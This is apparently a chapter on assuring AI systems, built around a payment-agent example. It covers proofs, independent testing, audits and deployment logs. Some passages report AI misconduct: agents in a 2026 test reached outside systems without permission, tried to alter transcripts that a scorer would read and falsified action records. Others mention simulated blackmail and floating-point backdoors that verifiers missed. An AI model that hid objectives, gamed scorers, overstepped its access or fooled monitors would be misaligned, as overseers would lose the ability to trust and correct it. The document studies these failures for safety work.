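A common method starts with the range of each pixel and calculates a range for every value in the network's first layer, then the second, and so on up to the final scores. If the lowest possible score for "7" is above the highest possible score for every other digit, the proof is complete. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the result is often inconclusive. The verifier can then split the set of images into smaller sets and try each of them, but the number of sets can grow very quickly.

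A proof covers only images close to x\*, and it does not show that "7" was the right label. A robustness proof for the monitor might show that the monitor still flags one known fraudulent invoice after tiny changes to the numbers that represent it, but the monitor could still miss the same fraud in different words.

Verification tools can attempt networks of widely varying size. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks that competing teams and outside groups proposed for the contest. The table gives four examples.

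| Network | Parameters | Input values that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 |
| Image generators for driving scenes | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| A sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 |

Teams could attempt verification at these sizes, but could not necessarily complete it. Some VGGNet16 tasks changed only a single pixel. The image generators are large but have only five inputs that vary, so there are far fewer possibilities to cover.

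The transformers are the most relevant to modern AI, because language models use the same basic design. The team that proposed them had to limit them to two or three narrow layers and replace one standard component. The resulting models classified only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The proofs covered changes of at most 1/255 in each colour value, the smallest step in a standard digital image. Fewer than half of the teams voted to put either the transformers or VGGNet16 in the competition's main track. The organisers planned another round for July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the limits may have changed since.

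Text inputs are even harder to check. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers a verifier that can run a language model but can't look inside it. In the worst case, the verifier has to try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ten-token texts, and checking a million a second would take around 3 × 10³³ years. A verifier can do better only if the inputs have a structure it can exploit, such as a fixed grammar. The payment agent's requests could have such a structure, with set fields for the amount and the payee, but the invoices the agent reads don't.

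It is also unclear which texts should count as close to each other. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tries to extend findings about a model's inner workings from single inputs to sets of similar ones. Its experiment on the first layer of BERT-tiny, a small language model, used three sets of five paraphrased sentences. Certificates that covered every small numerical change up to a fixed size could not distinguish two of the model's components, but certificates that covered a more carefully shaped set of changes could. This is progress on describing similar sentences, but it is still far from a proof that a monitor catches fraud.

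### When arithmetic breaks the proof

A verifier is sound if everything it declares true is true. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) showed that a verifier that is sound for a network in theory can still be wrong about that network when the network runs on a computer.

The difference comes from rounding. The standard 32-bit number format cannot represent 16,777,217, so a computer using it calculates 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 as 0. With 64 bits, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting first gives 1 even with 32 bits. Different processors and software libraries add numbers in different orders, and a computer doing many sums in parallel may change the order from one run to the next.

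Szász and colleagues used this to build an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. If the result was the one expected under the chosen conditions, the neuron triggered a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changed the network's answers. One version classified 98.11 per cent of digits correctly with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit arithmetic. Another was sensitive to the order of addition. On a graphics processor using PyTorch, its accuracy was 98.11 per cent with images in batches of ten and 0.11 per cent with images one at a time.

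Szász and colleagues then tried eight well-known verifiers, one of them in three settings, on the first 100 test images. All of them missed the backdoor that depended on 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Of the three backdoors that depended on the order of addition, all the verifiers caught the easiest, about half caught the second and none caught the hardest. The failure on precision is more serious because that backdoor worked in practice. The hardest order-based backdoor didn't activate in any of the eight computing environments they tried, although they argue that a sound verifier should still have found it.

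The backdoors in these experiments were planted deliberately, so the results don't show that ordinary rounding often invalidates a proof. But a company that buys its monitor from a supplier might reasonably worry about planted backdoors, and a robustness certificate would not rule them out. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the precision, rounding rules and order of operations in the deployed system and making the verifier follow exactly the same steps, but they did not build such a verifier. The payment gate can avoid the problem more easily by counting money in whole cents.

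### Can anyone prove safety in the physical world?

Some researchers want to go beyond proofs about software and prove that an AI's effects on the world will be safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
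- a verifier, which proves that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes.

For payments, the world model would have to include suppliers, thieves and hurried managers as well as the gate. The company might then get a proof that it doesn't lose money to fraud, which is much closer to what it wants than a proof that approvals match payments.

A proven protocol can still fail if the world model used in the proof is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argues that proving safety within a world model moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why. For example, if a self-driving car's world model allows other drivers to do anything, a crash is always possible and no proof of safety exists. If the model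 restricts what they do, the proof covers only drivers who stay within those restrictions, and engineers need evidence from real roads to know how many do.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that the verifier could handle the AI itself, because even a very small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than he thinks current tools can usefully verify. He also says that a proof is irrelevant to the real model if it treats the computer's rounded numbers as exact. That may be too strong as a general rule, but the attacks by Szász and colleagues show that the concern is real.

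Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines that make DNA should have to prove that each strand is safe for humans. He thinks this would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so nobody could write an adequate world model for such a proof.

Supporters of provable safety answer that the scientific foundations for it already exist. The known laws of physics appear to account for everything that happens in ordinary life, and engineers have reliable models of fluids, materials and circuits that agree with those laws. Some scientists have begun to write such models in Lean, so that a computer can check deductions from them. Critics accept that the basic laws are well established but deny that this helps much, because nobody calculates how a bridge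 or a cell behaves from particle physics. Engineers use approximations that suit one kind of problem, adjust them to fit measurements and add a safety margin for what they leave out. A proof that started from those approximations would inherit their errors.

The critics have the stronger argument, at least for biology. A theory can be true of every atom in a cell and still be useless for predicting whether a new strand of DNA is dangerous. The arguments are more evenly matched for bridges, because engineers know fairly well how large the errors in their models are and can include them in the specification.

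The supporters' second and stronger reply is that engineers should design systems from the start so that a proof is possible, as the designers of the payment gate did when they limited it to four kinds of step. Supporters don't claim that they can verify every system. This also answers the common objection that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop, because engineers need a proof only for the program they have chosen to build.

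However, designing a system for proof doesn't help with harm that occurs outside it. For example, the payment agent might send a supplier a series of ordinary messages that trigger an unknown fault in the supplier's database. To rule this out, the company would need an exact description of the supplier's software, including its undiscovered faults. The company could forbid the agent to send messages, but then the agent couldn't do its job.

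For this reason, some supporters argue for a narrower aim, which is to use proofs to protect the systems an AI might attack. A proof could show, for example, that a program has no security holes of a stated kind or that a device doesn't leak its secret keys. An AI could design such systems itself, as long as it supplied a proof with each design. People would not have to trust the AI, because a small, well-tested checker can confirm a proof even if it was very hard to find.

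Cost has so far been the main obstacle to this kind of work. Huang, Ebersold and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems*, note that people disagree considerably about whether machine-checked proofs are practical outside a few expensive, life-critical projects. Supporters expect AI to make proofs much cheaper, and the AI-written proofs in *Containment Verification* are early evidence for this. But one of the safety conditions in that paper was trivially true, so people will still need to check what the proofs show.

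Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-written verified software but doesn't think it can replace other safety work. He expects that machine learning will remain better than explicit programs at some tasks and that people will want to use it for them. He also doesn't think it would help to build AI only as a tool that answers questions, because a user could turn the tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action to take and automatically carrying out the answer. Other critics point out that a dangerous AI might act outside the protected systems. This is the problem of effect exclusivity on a much larger scale, and advocates of verified software have no complete answer to it.

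Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much of the harm has to pass through systems that engineers can describe exactly. A stolen payment has to pass through the company's software and the bank's, so a check that has been proven correct can stop many thefts if it is at the right point, even if nobody can model the thief. A dangerous strand of DNA does its damage inside a human body, where no such check exists, so the best place for a proof may be the machine that makes the strand. Engineers could prove that the machine refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers, but biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list.

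## What does testing by independent parties add?

A proof about the payment gate does not cover the monitor, the managers who sign approvals or most of the code around the gate, so the company has to test these. If it ran the tests itself, its engineers would tend to write test invoices with the kinds of fraud they already know about, which are also the kinds they built the monitor to catch. They would also decide whether a borderline case counts as a miss, and the company could withhold bad results.

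Independent testers are most useful when they choose the cases, score them and publish the results themselves. A tester who only scores invoices that the company supplied can prevent generous marking, but won't discover a fraud that the company left out. The right to publish matters because a monitor can pass a test by luck. Suppose a monitor that falls short of its target has a 20 per cent chance of passing each test. If the company pays for five separate tests and publishes only the best result, it has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, chance of a pass to show its customers.

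A test by an independent party is still a sample. An outsider who sends the monitor 5,000 fraudulent invoices learns how it handles those 5,000, but thieves will write different ones. Outsiders also know less about the business and may not realise, for example, that one honest supplier changes banks every January.

### How much the tester can see

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses a five-level scale of access based on earlier work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The right-hand column applies the scale to the payment monitor.

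| Level | What the tester gets | Example of what the tester could do |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's answers to the tester's inputs | Count how many fraudulent invoices the monitor misses |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as a summary of the training data | Look for kinds of fraud missing from the training data, then test those |
| Grey-box | Some of the values the model computes internally, usually under a confidentiality agreement | See whether altered bank details register inside the monitor even when it doesn't flag them |
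| White-box | The full model, its training data and the training process | Search the monitor for a planted backdoor |
| State-embedded | Access that a government body obtains through legal powers | Inspect the monitor without the supplier's consent |

Most outside testing of leading AI models is behavioural, with some extra documents or limited internal access. Even a little more information can help. When METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it also had the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of that reasoning helped the testers conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, although that confidence depends on the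 answers being true.

### Can a test show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't support some of the claims that laws and safety policies now call for, however well the testers do their work. Suppose one model has no hidden objective, while another has one but behaves well whenever it is tested. Both pass every test, so the tester gets the same results from each and can't tell them apart. Good behaviour in tests therefore can't rule out a dangerous tendency, although a single bad action can reveal one.

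Some researchers call a safety claim "fragile" if an outsider can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. Independent testing can provide a repeatable check, but it can't fix evidence of the wrong kind. For example, Szász and colleagues built a network with a planted backdoor that was active only with 32-bit arithmetic, so any number of outside tests on a 64-bit system would have missed it.

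That network responded to a difference in arithmetic, but a language model might respond to signs that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. For example, a payment agent might detect that every supplier in a test has an invented name, or that no invoice has a history of earlier payments.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reviewed about 1,300 transcripts from a cybersecurity test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The sample included only agents that had used an unauthorised message board. Many agents reasoned that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and some looked for ways to alter them. The scorer apparently never made the check that these agents were trying to defeat. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records of actions that the agents had falsified, although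 every case found was a small experiment. This figure measures what agents did when they knew they were being scored, not how often models recognise a disguised test.

How much a clean test record is worth depends on how often the model recognises a test. Let *r* be the share of tests that a model with a hidden objective recognises, and suppose it always behaves well in those. Let *m* be the chance that it misbehaves in a test it does not recognise. If the tests are independent of each other, the model passes *n* of them with probability

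(1 − (1 − *r*)*m*)ⁿ.

With *r* = 80 per cent and *m* = 5 per cent, a model with a hidden objective would pass all 300 tests about 5 per cent of the time. A tester who initially saw a 10 per cent chance of a hidden objective could lower that estimate to about 0.5 per cent after 300 passes, assuming that a model without one always passes. But with *r* = 99.9 per cent and the same *m*, a model with a hidden objective would pass all 300 tests 98.5 per cent of the time, so the tester would learn almost nothing from the passes.

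Both models therefore leave exactly the same record only if the deceptive model recognises every test or never happens to misbehave in the tests it doesn't recognise. Clean tests are evidence if a deceptive model would be less skilful than that, but nobody knows *r*. A tester could ask the model to sort test transcripts from real ones, but a model that hides an objective might also hide how well it can do this. Tests from one team are also not fully independent. If they all use the same invoice template, a model that recognises one may recognise the rest, and 300 passes may provide little more evidence than one.

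Behavioural tests catch serious misbehaviour. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite simulations in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail. The results show that those models did not hide everything, but not whether they have other tendencies that no test has yet brought out.

Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioural evidence as sufficient for many other claims, such as that a model has a capability, or that its bias or its sensitivity to specified changes stays within certain limits. They reject it as proof that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive. By this standard, an outsider can test the claim that the monitor misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, because the claim is about the monitor's outputs on a stated mix of requests. The exception would be a monitor whose supplier might have planted a backdoor.

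One objection is that regulators already accept test-based limits for aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand how those products fail, and that physics and chemistry restrict the conditions they can encounter. Another objection is that good controls make a model's aims less important. In the running example, an agent with a hidden aim of stealing still can't send a large payment without a matching approval, as long as every payment goes through the gate. Seth and Sankarapu agree that controls limit risk but point out that many laws require evidence about the model itself. Their reply is fair with respect to the laws, but the objection is a good one for the payment company, which cares more about stolen money than about its agent's aims.

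### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu propose that developers who already let outsiders test their models should also share evidence about how those models work internally. In their pilot scheme, the developer makes a specific claim, such as that the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and supports it in three ways:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values, has to recognise the requests that the claim is about.
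- Activation patching, which replaces some internal values with those from a different input, has to identify the parts of the model that produce the refusal.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training has to show that the relevant pattern emerged during that training.

An outside verifier repeats all this in a secure computing environment that keeps the model secret, then publishes the result even if the check fails. An independent body sets the minimum scores. For example, if the verifier picks one positive and one negative case at random, the probe must have at least a 95 per cent chance of giving the positive case the higher score.

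This threshold is based on a 2025 study in which probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If 1 response in 1,000 were deceptive, the probes would still raise about ten false alarms for every deception they caught. In another cited experiment, teams with access to the data and tools for examining a model's internals did much better at finding its hidden objective than a team with neither, so the comparison does not separate the value of the tools from the value of the data.

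Seth and Sankarapu admit that their proposal might replace one kind of fragile evidence with another. A probe can pick up a pattern that doesn't help produce the behaviour, and developers could train a model to score well on the probe. The scheme is practical today for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the secure environments can't yet handle the largest models at a reasonable cost. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if, for example, testers began to routinely catch hidden objectives before release without internal evidence.

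A more basic gap is that the scheme accepts only claims that a verifier can check against a set of test cases. A verifier can check that a model refuses a certain kind of request, but not that it has no hidden objective, unless somebody can say what the objective would look like. The pilot could therefore succeed completely without answering the question that motivated it.

Seth and Sankarapu also examined 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and found none under which outsiders could verify every kind of claim with the access they normally have. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original texts, and some of their ratings depend on what access they think outsiders should be able to get.

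### How the set-up shapes the result

A simulation can produce impressive results that depend mostly on how its designers built it. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested robot controls they had designed themselves, including a gate that checks each action beforehand and a monitor that tracks it as it is carried out. In 1,000 simulated trials, the gate blocked none of the 493 authorised actions and 490 of the 507 unauthorised ones, letting 17 through.

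Qin and colleagues attribute the lack of false rejections partly to the clean boundary between authorised and unauthorised actions in their simulation, and they expect some false rejections in real use. A robot with no gate also had none, simply because nothing ever rejected its actions. A similar simulation of the payment gate might include only payments that clearly match their approvals or clearly don't, and leave out awkward cases such as the Bank-World payments that fell slightly short of the approved amount.

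The monitor caught 61.3 per cent of the violations that began while a robot was working. But the designers had programmed it to detect a violation with a probability equal to a sensitivity setting, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 depending on the environment. When they raised the setting from 0.2 to 1, detection rose from 16.5 to 96.4 per cent. They explain that high settings cause more false alarms, but they don't report a false-alarm rate for that experiment, so a reader can't tell which setting would be best.

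They also tested the rule that a human must approve certain risky actions. The gate blocked every request that lacked approval, but a program granted approvals at random, so the test doesn't show how well people would use the gate.

Qin and colleagues published their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiment. Rerunning it unchanged would confirm the calculations but keep the same clean boundaries and made-up mix of violations, so outsiders would learn more by writing their own cases.

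### Investigating an incident from outside

In 2026, faulty isolation let some tests of AI models reach live systems. OpenAI reported that in one such test, in July, its models accessed systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigate how the agents had behaved.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search could have missed agents that took part in less obvious ways. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited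 them back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these transcripts were also in the first set.

The investigators then checked for gaps by taking 100 random messages and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90 per cent of it. The payment company's auditors could similarly pick random payments from the bank's statement and look for each one in the gate's log.

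Several things remained out of reach:

- The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, so they couldn't see how it would behave under other conditions.
- They found no case in which agents succeeded in deleting or editing messages or past logs, but couldn't rule it out.
- They couldn't read everything themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident.
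- Their agreement with OpenAI excluded some important questions, such as whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

OpenAI also chose the dates under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. They also disclose that some of their wording and redaction decisions reflected a concern that companies might stop inviting outsiders, but they stand by their conclusions.

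On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company could redact it and refuse access next time. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. Both points are reasonable. The report is good evidence about what the agents did during those days, because the investigators had most of the records and checked them for gaps. It is much weaker evidence about why the agents acted that way or whether they would do so again.

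METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, METR would have independent researchers lead those investigations or at least review them.

### Grading safety frameworks from documents

Outsiders assessing a company's governance system can rarely watch its staff at work, so they often start with its written rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades twelve AI companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks against 65 criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who is responsible for doing so. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

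Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many companies could improve by copying their competitors. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Anthropic's score applies to a policy that it replaced in February 2026.

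These grades assess what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without publishing the report on the model that its policy had led the graders to expect. Similarly, a grader could give the payment company full marks for a rule that employees lose their signing keys on the day they leave, without knowing whether anyone cancels the keys. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also acknowledge that they checked whether a policy described a process, not whether the process was any good.

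The graders weren't fully independent either. They worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place, and their criteria came from a paper led by one of the team. But they disclosed the connection with G42 and published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can judge the scores for themselves. The choice of criteria affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a wider range of evidence, gave Meta 5 and Google DeepMind 20.

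### What audit laws require

An auditor with access to internal records can check whether a company keeps its promises. Illinois will require such audits of the largest AI developers from 1 January 2028. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the governor signed the requirement into law on 6 July 2026 as part of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

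According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the audits are annual and apply to developers of frontier models (the most advanced AI models) with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and the maximum rises to $3 million after that.

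The law gives auditors much better access than most outside testers have. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers must provide all the materials an audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of their published documents, but can insist on security and confidentiality rules. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. After the audit, the developer has 30 days to publish a "high-level summary" of the report, so the public may not see the details.

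The greatest weakness of these audits is that the standards they check against may be vague. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the purpose of audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards. If a company's framework promises only that it "may consider" a safeguard, an auditor will find it hard to show that the company broke its promise. The low scores that Stelling and colleagues gave suggest this could happen often unless companies write firmer commitments before 2028.

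New York's legislature originally included a similar audit requirement in its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, but the final version left it out. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois law as the only AI law in the United States that required third-party audits. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system. The Illinois requirement wouldn't apply to the payment company if it only uses a model that someone else developed, so the company would have to commission its own audit of the gate, the monitor and the people who approve payments.

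## How are deployment records collected and turned into evidence?

An auditor who checks how a company runs its protocol depends on what the company recorded at the time. Suppose a thief changes the bank details on a regular supplier's invoice for $18,400, and the payment agent reads the invoice and requests the payment. The monitor doesn't flag the request, a manager approves it, the gate finds a matching approval, and the bank sends the money. Five weeks later, the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

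To use this case as evidence, the company has to reconstruct what happened, decide whether the monitor should have flagged the payment, and count the case alongside others like it. It can do this only if it saved the right information before anyone knew there was a problem.

### What the log must hold

| Item | Entry for the $18,400 payment | What the company can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The invoice, the supplier's file and the agent's request, as they were at the time | Whether the monitor could have seen the changed bank details |
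| Decision | Monitor: not flagged; gate: sent | Whether the monitor missed the payment or never received it |
| Reason | A suspicion score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.50 | Whether a lower threshold would have caught the theft |
| Versions | The agent's model, the monitor, the gate and the payment policy | Whether the fault is still in use |
| Context | New bank details two days earlier | Which other payments carry the same risk |
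| Human action | Who signed, what the screen showed, and when the manager opened and signed the request | Whether the manager had a fair chance to notice |
| Outcome | The bank's confirmation and, later, the supplier's complaint | Whether the decisions were right |

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a similar list but adds links showing which earlier information influenced each step. These links take the most resources to record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* proposes that developers build logs that also capture the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, and that companies using the agent protect the logs and set up alerts.

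The company doesn't yet know the outcome when the gate sends the money, so it has to record it later. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, recommends doing this in a new record that refers to the original, and never editing the original.

Who writes each entry also matters. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's actions may leave no trace outside its own log, and that agents often record their own approvals. If the only record of a manager's approval is the agent's own note, a hijacked agent could have invented the approval. The company should get the record of the approval from the signing service, the decision from the gate and the payment from the bank. It can then compare these records to find payments that bypassed the gate.

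### Records that are too thin

A company can have a large, well-organised log that still lacks the fact an investigator needs. Solozobov (2026), in *DEMM-Bench*, tested how easily this goes unnoticed. The benchmark asks whether an investigator could establish eight things about a decision:

- who acted;
- on whose authority;
- what the action was;
- which policy applied;
- what the decision was based on;
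- which data or resources the action touched;
- which versions were in use;
- how well the record supports each of these facts.

Solozobov generated 64 artificial cases in eight record formats. Eight cases were complete, and the other 56 had missing or contradictory information. A check for an activity trace linked to the decision wrongly accepted 48 of the 64 cases, as did a check for a valid record format. A check for a signed or chained ledger entry wrongly accepted 32. For the payment company, such an entry might prove that the gate sent payment 7 at 14:02 but not which approval rule was in force.

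We can learn little about real companies from these error rates, because Solozobov decided how many cases would be incomplete. A check that accepted everything would have been wrong in 56 cases. Two stricter checks and Solozobov's own scoring program made no false acceptances, although the program classified the eight facts correctly only 56 per cent of the time. The payment company could run a simpler test by picking a few old payments and asking someone outside the team to answer the eight questions using only the log.

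### Sampling, privacy and protection against tampering

A million payment records a year is manageable, but the full invoices and the agent's reasoning may take up too much space. The company could keep a short record of every payment, and a full record of every large, flagged or disputed payment and of a random sample of the rest. Without the random sample, it would have full records only of payments that somebody already had a reason to examine. It should note each payment's chance of being selected for a full record, because later estimates depend on it.

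Invoices contain names, account numbers and sometimes details of medical or legal services. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests redacting sensitive inputs, encrypting selected fields, allowing access only for stated purposes and managing how long the company keeps the data. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving people different views of the same record. An auditor would see policy versions and overrides, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, the reason for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

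Removing too much would make the record useless. If the company deleted all account numbers, nobody could see that the thief had changed one. The company could instead replace each number with a code calculated from the number and a secret key, so that the same account always gets the same code. An auditor could then see that the account had changed without learning either number.

To protect the log against alteration, many systems use a hash chain. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe one in their gate for company AI agents. For each record Rᵢ, the program calculates a fingerprint

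hᵢ = SHA256(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ Rᵢ),

where SHA256 is a standard fingerprinting function and ∥ means that the program joins the previous fingerprint to the new record. If someone changes an old record, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do those after it. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recalculate them all, so Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would keep the latest fingerprint somewhere else or sign it.

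Tallam tested a similar chain by deleting one record at random in each of 2,000 trials. The chain alone detected 88.2 per cent of the deletions. It missed those that removed the last record, because no later fingerprint depended on it. Adding regular confirmations of the latest fingerprint raised detection to 100 per cent. The logs in this test must have been short, since about one in eight random deletions hit the last record. A random deletion would almost never do so in a log of a million payments, but someone who had just stolen money would want to remove the newest entries, so the company should often send the latest fingerprint to an outside party. When the company deletes old data, it also has to keep enough of the fingerprints for an auditor to verify what remains.

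A chain of records can be intact and still leave out events, because signatures and cryptographic fingerprints protect only the entries that someone made. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* therefore treats intactness and completeness as separate conditions.

### Deciding whether the monitor was right

A log of a monitor's decisions becomes evidence about the monitor only after someone judges which decisions were correct. This step, called adjudication, needs different methods for actions the monitor allowed and actions it stopped. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain the difference using a safety monitor in a self-driving car. Each time the car's main system proposes a movement, the monitor either allows it or intervenes, for example by switching to a safer fallback.

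In one example, a car's monitor either allows a proposed movement or intervenes. Each call to the monitor counts as one decision, however many camera images it used. Ideally, the car logs the software version, the monitor's inputs and the driving conditions for every call. Assessors then judge each decision by a rule that they fixed beforehand and that doesn't use the monitor's own score. Under one such rule, the monitor should have intervened if the proposed movement would have violated a stated safety condition, and otherwise should have allowed it.

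When the monitor allows a movement and nothing else changes the car's course, later recordings show whether that was right, but when it intervenes, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. A car that brakes and stops safely may have avoided a crash or braked for no reason, so assessors have to reconstruct the missing outcome from the data before the intervention. Salako and Muhammad cite one team that replayed simulated drives with the monitor switched on, and another that calculated how a real car would have continued, including how other drivers might have reacted.

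The same four results are possible for the payment monitor.

| Monitor's decision | Correct decision | How the company finds out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | The supplier confirms it received the money | Correct |
| Allow | Flag | The supplier complains that it was never paid | False negative |
| Flag | Flag | Staff phone the supplier, who doesn't recognise the account | Correct |
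| Flag | Allow | Staff phone the supplier, who confirms the account | False positive |

Reconstruction is easier for payments than for driving, because whether the account belongs to the supplier doesn't depend on whether the payment goes through. But a theft may go unnoticed for months, whereas a car crash is obvious within seconds, so the company should treat recent payments as provisionally correct and check their status again later.

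Salako and Muhammad illustrate the final count with 50,000 decisions made under one set of driving conditions, of which two were false positives and two were false negatives. They assume that the assessors labelled every decision correctly, but acknowledge that reconstructions depend on the simulation and may be inconclusive. With so few failures, even a low rate of labelling errors can distort the count. If assessors mislabelled one decision in 10,000, they would make about five mistakes, which is more than the number of failures. The log also has to record whether each failure was a false positive or a false negative, because an assessor who sees only the total may be too optimistic about the monitor.

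### Misses that nobody reports

The payment company will find the monitor's false positives easily, because staff examine every flagged request. It will find a false negative only if someone complains or happens to notice. Suppose again that 100 of a year's million requests are harmful, and that the monitor flags 80 of them and misses 20. If suppliers report five of the missed thefts, the company will know of 85 harmful requests, five of them missed. It will calculate a miss rate of about 6 per cent, when the true rate is 20 per cent.

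To correct this, staff can review a random sample of the payments that the monitor allowed. They would need to phone the supplier, since rereading the invoice might only repeat the monitor's mistake, and they shouldn't see the monitor's score before judging a payment.

If staff checked 1,000 of the roughly 990,000 allowed payments at random, they would have only a 2 per cent chance of finding any of the 20 thefts. They would do better to check some kinds of payment more often than others. Suppose 15 of the 20 thefts are among 5,000 payments to accounts that changed recently. If staff checked 1,000 of those at random, they would find about three thefts. Each would stand for five, because staff checked one payment in five, so staff would estimate 15 thefts in this group. An estimate based on three cases is rough, but the complaints alone would have shown only five thefts. Staff should also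 check a few of the remaining 985,000 payments, in case thieves are using an unexpected method.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Failures can stay hidden even when a system has many automatic checks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents in which a personal AI assistant was failing while every automatic indicator showed that it was healthy. The incidents occurred from 9 April to 2 June 2026. Wu designed and runs the assistant, which carries out about 40 scheduled jobs, such as summarising news and research, and sends the results by chat message.

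| Type of silent failure | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or operating system | 1 | Malformed text crashed a monitoring script, which stayed down for seven days |
| Wrong assumptions about the set-up | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors hidden or stripped of their cause | 5 | 67 automatic checks ran no code at all and passed for months |
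| False content generated from errors | 4 | The assistant turned stored error messages into a report on a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened |
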